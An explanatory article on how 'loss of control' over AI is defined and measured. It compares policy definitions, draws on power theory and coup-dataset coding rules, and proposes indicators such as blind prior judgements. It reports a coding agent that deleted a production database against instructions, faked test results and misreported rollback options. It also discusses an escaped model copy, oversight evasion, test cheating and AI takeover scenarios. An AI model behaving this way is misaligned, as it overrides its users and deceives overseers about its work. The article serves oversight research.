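# Operational definitions and indicators of AI-driven loss of human control

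## What loss of human control means

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), *loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. The idea dates back at least to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which contains a long argument that machines might one day outgrow their makers. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Alan Turing cited the novel the one time he wrote about losing control. Two other pioneers of computing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, raised the same concern. The phrase now also appears in official documents, including a California statute and the European Union's guidance for developers of the most capable AI models.

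Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes some researchers who consider human extinction a plausible outcome, and others who expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree partly about what will happen and partly about what the term means. Loss of control happened years ago if the term covers every disobeyed instruction, but it has not happened yet if the term covers only a permanent takeover.

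Other industries offer little help in defining "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, looked at how several of them use the phrase. In aviation, it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path. In the nuclear sector, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that the problem is deeper in AI, because many writers discuss the loss of control without first defining control.

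### Ways of losing control

In *active* loss of control, an AI system works against oversight, for instance by concealing what it does or blocking attempts to shut it down. In *passive* loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe how competitive pressure and trust in the systems lead organisations to delegate important decisions. These decisions then become too complex or opaque for people to intervene effectively in practice, even if they keep the formal right to do so.

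Loss of control can also be fast or slow. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a "decisive" loss, an overt and quick takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which threats and weaknesses build up until humans lose control. Either kind can be active or passive. An active loss could be gradual if an AI system quietly gathered money and computer access over several years, and a passive loss could be sudden if a ministry handed a whole class of decisions to software in one day.

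A system with the wrong goals can also still be under human control. Researchers call a system *aligned* with its developer if it robustly pursues the objectives the developer intends. Uuk and colleagues treat alignment as sufficient for control but not necessary, because strong enough safeguards might contain a misaligned system. Evidence about a system's goals is therefore not enough to determine whether people can still stop it.

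People can lose control of society's direction as well as of an AI system. This happens when they can no longer steer the economy, the law or the government towards outcomes they care about. A fall in that ability is *disempowerment*, and it can happen even if no AI system disobeys. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that enough disruption can cause humans to lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if automated trading wrecked a country's payment system, neither people nor AI would control the economy.

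### Four test cases

One real case and three invented ones help to show what a definition includes and what it leaves out.

The *database case* is a real incident from July 2025. A coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software for a user) on Replit's software platform deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The AI Incident Database's page on SaaStr, the affected business, also lists fabricated test results and fake data. The agent wrongly told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually and that Replit's chief executive announced new safeguards, including automatically separating development and production databases.

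In the hypothetical *escaped-copy case*, a model runs for ten days on servers that its developer cannot reach. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, recounts a real but milder incident. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed in July 2026 that it had detected and contained an autonomous AI agent inside its infrastructure.

In the *benefits-office case*, also hypothetical, officials formally decide claims for public benefits but accept 95% of an AI system's recommendations. The officials may be carefully checking a system that is nearly always right, or they may have stopped checking months ago.

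The last hypothetical case is the *loyal-AI case*, in which a head of government uses AI systems to bypass officials who would refuse unlawful orders. The systems do exactly what their user tells them.

### Four definitions side by side

Much of the policy discussion draws on four documents. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park mandated the Safety Report, which over 100 experts helped prepare. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) is a voluntary tool that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). *Strengthening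 Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute RAND, is written for people who would have to manage an emergency.

| Source | What has gone wrong | Must control be hard to regain? | Which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, Safety Report | AI systems operate outside "anyone's control" | Yes: "extremely costly or impossible" | General-purpose systems, much more capable than those of early 2026 |
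| Singapore Consensus | AI systems operate outside "human control" | Yes: "no clear path to regaining control" | "Advanced" systems |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | People lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Somani and colleagues, RAND | "Human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an AI system | Not stated, but unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences follow | Autonomous, general-purpose systems |

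**Irreversibility.** The 2025 edition of the Safety Report had the same "no clear path" test that the Singapore Consensus still has. Stix and colleagues complained that this wording left unclear whether loss of control included cases where recovery was possible but extremely difficult and expensive. The 2026 edition includes these cases, but does not put a figure on "extremely costly". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the new wording because that wording restricts emergency planning to catastrophic and existential risks. The paper bases its response framework on the distinction between costly and impossible recovery. In the EU Code, difficulty of reversal is only a "contributing" characteristic of a systemic risk, so a risk can qualify without it.

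Stix and colleagues argue that the database case counts as loss of control under the EU wording but not under the Safety Report's. Lemkin gave the agent an explicit instruction more than once, and it did the opposite. On a plain reading, he had lost the ability to direct it reliably, which meets the EU wording. It doesn't meet the Safety Report's because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues used the 2025 edition, but the 2026 test gives the same result because recovery was neither extremely costly nor impossible. Bengio and colleagues also exclude such cases. They treat present-day misbehaviour as a reliability problem and reserve "loss of control" for systems that use much greater capabilities to undermine oversight.

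The case fits the EU Code's description of loss of control, but the Code deals with *systemic* risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. The deletion of one company's database, since recovered, is far too small to qualify.

The escaped-copy case shows why any test of irreversibility is hard to apply in practice. On the third day nobody knows whether the copy will run for ten days or ten years. An official using the EU wording could classify the event at once, since the developer cannot shut the model down. An official using the Safety Report's wording would first have to estimate how difficult it will be to regain control and find out whether the owner of the servers could switch them off. If the owner could, the copy would not be outside "anyone's" control, even though its developer had lost control of it. Uuk and colleagues avoid the second problem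 by defining loss from the developer's point of view, which makes cases easier to classify but leaves out everyone else who might be able to act.

**Oversight or control.** Oversight is watching and checking, while control is being able to change what happens. People can have one without the other. A night guard who sees a fire on a monitor but has no extinguisher has oversight without control. Officials at the benefits office can reject any recommendation, but they may have stopped checking them. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment that gives good reason to suspect this. Its 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

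None of the four definitions clearly covers the benefits office. Under the EU wording, the officials can still direct the system or turn it off. The RAND wording looks closer because it stresses failed oversight, but it concerns an autonomous, general-purpose AI and potentially catastrophic consequences, and a tool that recommends decisions on claims may be neither autonomous nor general-purpose. The Safety Report's chapter on loss of control deals only with the active kind and leaves over-reliance mostly to a separate chapter on human autonomy. The Singapore Consensus includes "passively ceding control" and mentions gradual, systemic change in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, but an office that could overrule its software tomorrow still has a clear way to regain control.

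**Capability.** Definitions also differ on how capable the AI must be. Bengio and colleagues list abilities that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, evading oversight and autonomous replication. In February 2026 they judged that systems showed early signs of these abilities, but at levels too low to cause loss of control. The 2025 Singapore Consensus referred to "advanced" systems and gave artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) as an example. The 2026 edition keeps "advanced" but drops the example. The EU ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so its threshold rises as the technology improves. A system that was at the frontier in 2025 may later fall below that threshold without becoming any easier to shut down.

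The loyal-AI case fits none of the definitions because the head of government controls the AI. Other people have lost their power to refuse, which was a check on unlawful government. The EU Code mentions "concentration of power" separately from loss of control, as an example of a wider class of risks. Anyone who wants a single measure to cover both this case and the escaped copy will have to specify whose control is at stake and over what.

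### From a definition to an alarm

People need more than a definition to know when to act. Suppose a town wants to warn its residents about river floods. Its *definition* of a flood might be river water covering streets that are normally dry. The duty officer cannot watch every street, so she reads the height of the water at a gauge. That height is an *indicator*, an observable quantity that serves as evidence of something harder to observe. At four metres, the official status changes from "high water" to "flood warning". Four metres is a *threshold*, the value at which a case moves from one category to the next. If the town's rules also require her to close the riverside road at four metres, the threshold is also a *trigger*, because a required action is attached to it.

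The gauge, the threshold and the response can fail separately. A jammed gauge may show two metres while water runs down the high street. The gauge may be accurate but the threshold too high. Or the alarm may sound on time, but nobody has the key to the road barrier.

None of the four AI definitions includes a way to measure loss of control. An *operational definition* would need observations and rules that lead different people to classify the same case alike. To write one, someone would have to decide how many instructions in a thousand a model may ignore before its users can no longer direct it "reliably", whose instructions count, and whether a failure that lasts four minutes matters. The Singapore Consensus describes risk thresholds, often based on model evaluations, that can serve as early warnings or red lines. But Bengio and colleagues caution that it remains hard to say when a model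 is likely enough to undermine control to justify compulsory measures. Capabilities may also interact in poorly understood ways, so even an agreed threshold could be crossed without anyone being sure of it.

### What goes wrong without agreement

Stix and colleagues worry first that if officials announce a loss of control each time an agent deletes the wrong files, the public will learn to ignore the phrase, and sceptics will have some reason to call the whole risk speculative. But if only permanent loss counts, every smaller failure is recorded as an ordinary malfunction, including those that should have served as warnings. Stix and colleagues try to avoid both problems by sorting events into three degrees instead of two categories.

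The lack of a shared definition also matters in an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. Without these, one agency could start shutting down data centres while another waited for proof that anything unusual had happened.

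A legal duty to assess or report loss of control is hard to enforce if the developer and the regulator can each defend a different reading of the term. Stix and colleagues note that a model that cheats to get a high score on a test is arguably not being reliably directed, so the broadest reading of the EU wording might cover behaviour that developers already see in testing. The narrowest readings might not apply until it was too late to file a report.

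The work therefore starts by defining whose power is at stake and what would count as losing it. Written rules then make it possible to record events consistently and grade their severity and persistence. Slow change needs separate measures because it may never produce an event to record. Evaluations of AI models add evidence about harms that have not yet occurred. Once these definitions, rules and measures exist, institutions can set warning levels, and legislators can attach duties to them.

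## Deciding whose power to measure, and how it shows

A definition of lost control has to specify who loses control and over what. In the loyal-AI case, the head of government gains power over the state, while the officials who used to refuse unlawful orders lose theirs. An observer who measured only the head of government's power would record no loss.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Ze Shen Chin and colleagues, treats every claim about control as relative to who holds it and at what level. When the *Titanic* sank, the captain lost his ship and his life, while some passengers lost their luggage and arrived late but still reached America. The paper applies the same thinking to AI at three scales: individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity. Humanity is the hardest to observe because it has no central authority and no stated objectives to compare with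 its results. A definition that includes "humanity loses control" therefore needs an observable stand-in for humanity, such as governments or voters, and different choices will give different answers.

### Control as reaching one's own goals

Most official definitions concern control of an AI system, whereas Chin and colleagues define people as being in control when they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so people who want the sun to rise don't control the sunrise.

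One definition of control separates the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* it uses to reach it. A delivery company is an entity, and its system includes trucks, drivers and pay rules. The function f(g, s) equals "yes" if the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* is likely to achieve it. An entity is in control of a goal if at least one system available to it gives a "yes". A benefits ministry could therefore be in control of paying claims on time but not of paying them correctly.

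The definition comes with four requirements, and an observer could see each of them fail.

An entity must be able to set and change goals. A deadlocked parliament can't do this, and neither can an organisation that finds it too expensive to replace its software when its aims change. At the benefits office, the sign of failure would be that the minister announces a new policy and the software's recommendations never reflect it.

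The entity also needs a working *control loop*: it must sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea ran a promotion with an AI-generated slogan that many people read as mocking the country's pro-democracy movement. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process. According to press reports that Chin and colleagues cite, some signed off without opening the attachments, and somebody added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. A log of who opened which file would reveal such failures before they became a scandal.

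*Requisite variety*, a term from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, means having enough capacity to cope with whatever the environment brings. A heating system lacks it if it is too weak for a blizzard, or if its owner has capped its output to save fuel. When AI takes over a task, the loss of human capacity may stay hidden until people have to do the task themselves. Chin and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the experimenters then withdrew without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who never had the assistant. A claims office could run a similar check by switching off its software for a day and counting how many claims the staff process correctly.

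The last requirement is *goal alignment*, which means that the goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole. If a delivery company rewards its drivers for scanning barcodes at the right address, they may scan the parcels without delivering them. In the Netherlands, authorities used AI between 2013 and 2019 to flag "high-risk" benefit claimants, and thousands of families were falsely accused of fraud. An observer can suspect misalignment when the metric a system is optimizing improves while the outcome people wanted gets worse. For instance, the number of flags might rise along with the share that claimants overturn on appeal.

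The four requirements overlap, which makes cases hard to classify in a dataset. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Chin and colleagues attribute the accident to a lack of requisite variety if launching that morning was a sound goal, but to goal misalignment if the pressure to launch quickly was the underlying fault. Both readings help explain the accident, so people coding it would need a rule about which takes priority to classify it consistently. Chin and colleagues also leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to context, so users of their definition have to set the thresholds themselves.

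### Power as a difference in probabilities

The benefits office could have a working control loop on paper while its officials simply do what the software recommends. To find out how much the software changes their decisions, an observer needs a measure of influence. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed one in *The Concept of Power* (1957), starting from the idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A police officer who makes drivers turn off a road they would have continued along has power over them, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right has none, because they would do that anyway.

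Dahl turned this into a formula, in which *w* is something A does and *x* is B's response:

M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w)

The first term is the probability of the response when A acts, and the second is its probability when A does not. If a president's television appeal raises the chance of the Senate voting for a tax increase from 0.1 to 0.4, M is 0.3. If M is zero, A's action makes no difference. M is negative if A's action makes the response less likely, as when a son goes swimming because his father asked him to mow the lawn. Dahl also required that A's action come before B's response and that there be some connection between the two.

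Dahl's formula makes power observable as the difference between two rates. It doesn't depend on A's intentions, so an observer can apply it to software without deciding whether software has intentions. Dahl limited power to relations among people, and people usually decide how the software is set up. If a ministry has tuned the system to reject more claims, the system's influence on officials is at least partly the ministry's.

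The formula also picks up the loss in the loyal-AI case. Suppose that unlawful orders used to fail 90% of the time when officials refused to carry them out and 10% of the time when they complied. The officials' refusal then had an M of 0.8. Once AI systems carry out the orders, they fail 10% of the time whatever the officials do, and M drops to zero. Every official may still have the same job and title. (Voting-power indices apply a related idea to committees, by counting how often one member's vote would change the result.)

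The second probability is harder to estimate because it describes what would have happened without A. Dahl and two colleagues faced this problem when they ranked 34 US senators by their influence on the Senate between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what senators did before each vote, so they used the votes themselves. Dahl recognised that a senator who always guessed how the majority would vote, and then voted with it, would top the ranking without having influenced anyone. He called this the problem of the chameleon. Observing senators before the vote would solve it, but Dahl doubted that enough such observations would ever exist. An office that uses AI can collect them more easily, because its software can record an official's judgement before it displays a recommendation.

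Dahl also warned against adding different kinds of power together. He could get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He saw no valid way to say whether he or the police had more power. For the same reason, an index that added an AI system's influence on benefit claims to its influence on share prices would have no clear meaning.

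### Decisions that never reach the table

In a 1961 study, Dahl examined local politics in New Haven by checking whose preferences prevailed on key issues. Different groups won on different issues, so he and his colleagues concluded that no single elite ran the city. The standard objection is that this method covers only issues that people openly contest.

In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) accepted that A exercises power by taking part in decisions that affect B, but argued that A also exercises it by limiting what people discuss. They later called the practice of restricting decisions to "safe" issues *nondecision-making*. An observer looking for this second kind of power needs different evidence, such as complaints that nobody put on an agenda or options that are missing from a form.

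Suppose 1,200 people apply to the benefits office, and the software closes 200 of the applications as incomplete before any official opens them. A study of only the other 1,000 might find that officials use excellent independent judgement. To include the 200 people who never got a decision from a human, the study has to count applications from when they arrive.

Dahl's formula can handle this case. The action is the software closing a file, and the response is that no official considers the file. The objection therefore applies more to his choice of decisions to study than to his definition of power.

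Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that Bachrach and Baratz's concept does not help empirical research and mixes up covert control by particular people with a general bias in how a society works. Bachrach and Baratz had already conceded that identifying these barriers is partly subjective, but they denied that this made the idea useless. Debnam's distinction is worth keeping for AI. A manager may have set the software to close incomplete claims to save money, or the software may have learned to do so from old data that nobody examined. The applicants lose either way, so a dataset should include both cases, but a person's power explains the outcome only in the first.

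### Shaping what people want

Neither approach works well for people who have no complaint. The social theorist Steven Lukes made this criticism in a 1974 essay that became the first chapter of Lukes (2005), *Power*. Dahl's camp and its critics both assumed that power shows up only where there is actual conflict. Lukes replied that the most effective use of power is to prevent conflict from arising. In passages quoted in *Lukes on power* (2010), he describes a *latent conflict* between the interests of the powerful and the "real interests" of those they exclude, who may not be aware of those interests.

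Any definition of control based on achieving goals has difficulty with people who have stopped wanting something, because not having it no longer counts as a failure. If AI systems taught a population to expect very little, its members might set modest goals, achieve all of them and count as being in control. Chin and colleagues partly address this by ranking goals, which lets them identify when someone's everyday aims have drifted from their deeper ones, but only as long as the deeper ones don't change.

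Critics of Lukes usually object that somebody has to decide what other people's real interests are, and that an observer may substitute their own preferences. Lukes answered that claims about interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. For instance, if rejected claimants started to appeal in large numbers once they learned how the benefits software works, that would suggest they had accepted their rejections because they didn't know enough to object. If they learned this and still didn't appeal, the hypothesis would look weaker, although some might lack the time or money.

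This kind of influence is very hard to establish for one person. In 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail went to the Queen's residence with a crossbow, intending to kill her, after an AI companion had encouraged him. Chin and colleagues present this as a case of someone's goals moving away from his higher values. But Dahl's formula requires the probability that Chail would have gone anyway, and nobody can observe that. Influence on groups is easier to measure, because researchers can randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not and compare what the two groups want afterwards.

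### Power or luck

The political philosopher Brian Barry defined power as a person's ability to change outcomes in the direction they want, as quoted in *Power and Luck* (2012), an article on Lukes's website. Someone who gets the outcome they want without changing anything is lucky rather than powerful, so a high success rate is not enough to show power.

Selck and Steunenberg (2004), in *Between Power and Luck*, applied Barry's question to the European Parliament. They compared what the Parliament wanted with what it got, and asked whether the match was due to its own power or to other EU institutions happening to hold similar positions. They found that the Parliament had been rather influential under the co-decision procedure, in which it legislates jointly with national governments, but "lucky" in other cases.

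Luck can also be predictable. *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (Dowding, 2003) defends the idea that some groups regularly get what they want because of how their society works, without having to do anything. *Power and Luck* criticises the way both Barry and Dowding separate luck from power. "Luck" may be the wrong word when a group benefits from the same arrangement year after year.

For AI, the distinction matters most when things are going well. People could live comfortably alongside very capable AI systems whose aims happened to match theirs. On Barry's definition these people would be lucky, and they might not find out that they had no power until they asked for something different. So an indicator of people's satisfaction with outcomes could stay high until their aims and the systems' aims diverged.

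### Two offices with the same 95%

The same question arises at the benefits office, where officials accept 95% of the AI system's recommendations. Two such offices, each with 1,000 files, could reach that rate in different ways. In the first, officials judging alone would disagree with the AI on 200 files, but they switch to its view on 150 of them after seeing its recommendation. In the second, officials judging alone would agree with the AI on 950 files, and they do not switch on the other 50.

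| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Files on which officials judging alone agree with the AI | 800 | 950 |
| Files on which they switch to its view | 150 | 0 |
| Final agreement | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |
| M, the effect of showing the recommendation | 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |

Neither the agreement rate nor the override rate can distinguish the offices. The override rate is 5% in both, so even tracking it for years would not reveal a difference. M differs between the offices, but its value of 0.15 in the first understates the AI's influence there because the average includes 800 files on which there was no disagreement. When there was disagreement, officials gave way 75% of the time.

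These officials may even be influencing the software, rather than the reverse. If the supplier trained the software on their past decisions, the high agreement rate shows how well it has learned to copy them.

One way to separate the offices is to collect *blind prior judgements*, in which the official reads the file and records a decision before the software reveals its recommendation. This shows exactly which decisions changed, but officials may stick to an answer because they have already committed to it, which would hide some of the AI's normal influence. They may also change their minds simply because they have looked at the file twice. A comparison group that rereads files without advice can correct for the effect of rereading. If that group moved to the AI's unseen view on 20 files in 1,000, only about 130 of the 150 switches would be due to the advice.

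The other method is to *randomise the advice*. The software makes a recommendation on every file but hides it on a random half. In the first office, the officials' decisions should match the AI's on about 475 of the 500 files where the advice was visible and about 400 of the 500 where it was hidden. In the second office, they should match on about 475 in both halves. Officials don't have to commit to an answer beforehand, but the office learns only the size of the effect, not which decisions the advice changed. The office could learn both by using the two methods on separate samples.

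Either test can still fail if it is run too late. Officials who have used the software for five years may have learned to reach its answers even when they can't see them. The first office would then look like the second because the AI's influence had become so thorough, which is Lukes's problem on a small scale. The best protection is to collect independent judgements before the software is introduced or, failing that, to test officials who have never used it.

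A large M does not prove that anything has gone wrong, because the AI may have been right on all 150 files and the officials right to follow it. To find out whether officials are still checking the recommendations, the office could have them review closed cases with known answers, some with wrong recommendations attached. If they accept the wrong recommendations about as often as the right ones, they have stopped exercising meaningful oversight.

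### What people can lose

Measures of influence don't specify what the loss of control consists of. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. The evidence in the last column of the table is one way to observe each form.

| Form | What people lose | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate power over what they do | How far others can change their behaviour, and whether they can contest it |
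| Incapacitation | The ability to build a flourishing life | Access to food, shelter, income and social ties |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity's influence over the shape of civilisation | Whether large collective decisions still change when people want something different |

Power over someone is not always domination. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players consent and benefit. Bales notes that domination can also be an ability that nobody uses, although he concentrates on cases where somebody exercises it. Unused power is a problem for Dahl's measure, because an observer can't estimate the effect of an action that has never happened. If a company could shut off a city's AI-run water supply but never has, there is no data about what the city would do under that threat.

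The three forms can occur separately. AI systems might take the resources people need without giving anyone orders, which would be incapacitation without domination. Bales also imagines AI systems building a civilisation across the galaxy while humans keep control of most of the Earth's resources. People could still live well, but they would have no say in most of what civilisation became.

He also argues that a gain in AI power is not always a human loss. It is a loss if power means domination, because one party's power is then by definition another's subjection. But if power means the ability to get things done, both parties can gain. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, becomes richer, and other people become healthier. Figures on how much money or computing power AI systems control are therefore weak evidence of disempowerment unless other figures show what has happened to people.

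Bales's categories also show that loss of control and disempowerment can each occur without the other. In the escaped-copy case, the developer cannot stop the model for ten days, but it might be that nobody loses their income or their vote. At the benefits office, a claimant whom the system wrongly rejects may be unable to pay the rent, even though the officials could overrule the system at any time.

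In the loyal-AI case, the head of government can dominate a whole country, but humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because he counts even the whims of a single human dictator as human influence. He focuses on AI systems that seize power for themselves and sets aside cases in which people use AI to seize it. An indicator designed for humanity as a whole could therefore show no change while millions of citizens lost any say in how their country was run. To detect that loss, an observer would have to look at who within the country can still refuse an order, and would need rules for deciding when a leader's use of obedient AI amounts to a seizure of power.

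## Defining a seizure of control, with the rules of coup datasets

To compare hundreds of events across countries and decades, political scientists who study coups need rules for deciding when someone has seized power. These *coding rules* specify whether and how a case enters a dataset. Powell and Thyne (2011) found coups harder to define than Claude Welch had suggested in 1970, when he called a coup "a sharp, clear event, easy to date". Their paper, *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compares 14 earlier studies, whose definitions differ on who can carry out a coup and by what means. Several leave one of these points undefined.

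### What counts as an attempt

Powell and Thyne record a coup attempt when soldiers or other elites within the state openly and illegally try to unseat the sitting executive.

The *target* has to be the chief executive. In 1959 the Argentine military forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign, but Frondizi stayed in office, so the event doesn't count. Neither does a revolt by Nepalese police against their officers over poor food, because nobody directly challenged the prime minister.

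The *perpetrators* must belong to the state, as members of the armed forces, the security services or the civilian government. This excludes revolutions and most civil wars. Some earlier researchers counted only soldiers as perpetrators. Soldiers lead most coups, according to *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026). But civilians in government often start an attempt, and the army then decides whether it succeeds. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed in 1962 because he couldn't win enough military support. Counting only soldiers would leave out failures like his and make coup attempts seem to succeed more often than they do.

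Foreigners may help, but they can't be the main actors. The 1953 overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran counts as a coup because Iranians carried it out, though it probably would not have happened without the CIA. The fall of Idi Amin in 1979 doesn't count, because the Tanzanian army drove him out of Uganda.

The attempt must also be *illegal*. In 2008, during mass protests, a Thai general bluntly advised the prime minister to step down. This was lawful political pressure, so it does not count as an attempt.

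*Violence* is not required. Most coups are bloodless, and Powell and Thyne set no minimum number of deaths.

Finally, the attempt must be *overt*, meaning that someone has visibly moved to take power. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because the press often misses them and governments have a motive to invent them as an excuse for repression. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and nobody can know whether they would have acted.

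### Why success means seven days

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful only if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. They code the 1991 coup in the Soviet Union as a failure because its leaders removed President Gorbachev from power for only three days. The leaders had seized power in some sense, but few people would call the coup a success.

They admit that the one-week threshold is "somewhat arbitrary" and that a test used by the political scientist Rosemary O'Kane has a stronger basis in theory. She counted a coup as successful if it installed a government of the conspirators' own choosing, which requires a researcher to know what the conspirators wanted. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, its leaders held elections and banned members of the military from standing. By O'Kane's test, they failed if they had wanted to rule but succeeded if they had only wanted to remove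 the president. Their speeches don't settle the matter, because nearly all coup leaders say they are acting for freedom and democracy. A researcher can, however, use news reports to check whether they held power for a week.

*Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015* (Marshall and Marshall, 2016) instead counts a coup as successful only if the new executive exercises effective authority for at least a month. If a junta fell on its tenth day, its coup would be a failure in this dataset but a success in the other.

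The seven-day rule also removes only some of the guesswork about motives. Powell and Thyne still need to know what an assassin wanted, because they count a killing as a coup attempt only if there is evidence of a wider conspiracy and an attempt to take over the government.

### From 2,141 candidates to 457 attempts

To build the dataset, Powell and Thyne merged the 14 earlier sources into a list of 2,141 possible coups between 1950 and 2006. Many entries lacked a month or day, and the researchers matched 882 of these to entries with fuller dates, which left 1,259 to investigate. For 377 of those, at least two sources agreed on the exact date and outcome. The researchers confirmed another 73 from historical accounts and rejected nearly all the rest. A search of news reports up to 2010 added seven cases. The final list has 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded.

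Most of the work therefore consisted of throwing things out.

| Reason for discarding an event | Share of discarded events |
|---|---|
| No evidence that it happened | 21.1% |
| No overt attempt to seize control | 20.6% |
| Fighting by rebels or insurgents | 18.9% |
| Unclear which event the source meant | 11.0% |
| The chief executive seized power | 6.4% |
| The challenge was not against the executive | 5.7% |
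| Legal attempt to remove the executive | 5.6% |
| Popular protest | 5.3% |
| Assassination attempt | 3.1% |
| Action by foreign governments or mercenaries | 2.2% |

The largest group may include real coups that English-language newspapers missed, since 77% of Powell and Thyne's sources come from the *New York Times*. Powell and Thyne checked whether the unconfirmed events clustered in particular regions or periods and found no statistically significant pattern. This result is reassuring, but searching local archives would have been a stronger test.

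Powell and Thyne also published the candidate events they rejected. In their codebook, they describe a file of all the candidates, with separate yes-or-no columns for reasons to exclude an event, such as "legal", "protest" or "no overt action". A researcher who disagrees with a rule can find the events it removed and put them back. A dataset of AI incidents could do the same, which would matter even more because nobody in that field yet knows which exclusions will turn out to be mistakes.

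### Conspiracies, branches of government and motives

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, based at the University of Illinois, is the largest global registry of coups. It uses a wider definition, which the Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) sets out in five criteria. First, one or more people must start the coup. They don't need to hold any office, and their position determines only which type of coup the Center records. Second, the target must have meaningful control over national policy, so it could be a legislature or a court. Third, there must be a credible threat to the leaders' hold on power. Fourth, the means must be illegal or irregular. Fifth, the effort must be organised.

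Cline's researchers also include some events that Powell and Thyne exclude. They call a coup *realised* if it displaces the target's authority. Unrealised coups are either *attempted*, if the perpetrators acted but failed, or *conspiracies*, if the perpetrators were stopped before they acted.

The Cline Center applied these rules in public after a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Two days later, its *What Do We Call What Happened on January 6th?* (2021) found that the event met three of the criteria. The researchers could not yet say whether the attackers wanted to change who controlled the government or only to disrupt it, or how far they had organised in advance. By the end of the month, the Center had enough evidence to call it an attempted coup. In December 2022 it concluded that the event was also an attempted *auto-coup*, citing new evidence of President Trump's involvement.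 It used the same criteria each time. Such provisional coding would suit AI incidents, where investigators may need months to reconstruct what a system did.

A third approach sorts coups by what they would change. Chin, Carter and Wright (2021), in *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, introduced the Colpus dataset, which separates *regime change* coups from *leader reshuffling* coups. A reshuffling coup leaves the ruling coalition in place under a new leader, while a regime change coup significantly alters the coalition. Researchers had long known that poor countries have more coups, but with this distinction Chin and colleagues found that poverty predicts only regime change coups.

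The distinction is also difficult to apply. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* uses a similar split and lists 78 successful coups in autocracies between 1970 and 2006, of which 40 were reshuffling coups and 38 changed the regime. For failed coups, the coders had to imagine the government that would have followed. When Haitian Coast Guard ships shelled the presidential palace in 1970, the coders called it an attempted regime change, partly because President Duvalier had sidelined the Coast Guard and its commander would probably have excluded Duvalier's family from power. The appendix states that such decisions can be subjective and gives the reasoning for each one.

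### How far the counts disagree

By 2024, the updated Powell and Thyne dataset contained 491 coup attempts, 245 of them successful (Zhu 2024, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*). The Cline Center's current total is more than twice as large.

| | Powell and Thyne, updated | Cline Center |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1950 to 2024 | 1945 to early 2026 |
| Successful | 245 | 472 |
| Attempted but failed | 246 | 408 |
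| Conspiracies | Excluded | 281 |
| Total | 491 | 1,161 |

Conspiracies explain less than half of the gap. Even among successful coups, which should be the easiest to identify, the Cline Center's list is almost twice as long as the other. It covers a few more years, but most of the difference probably comes from its wider rules on perpetrators and targets.

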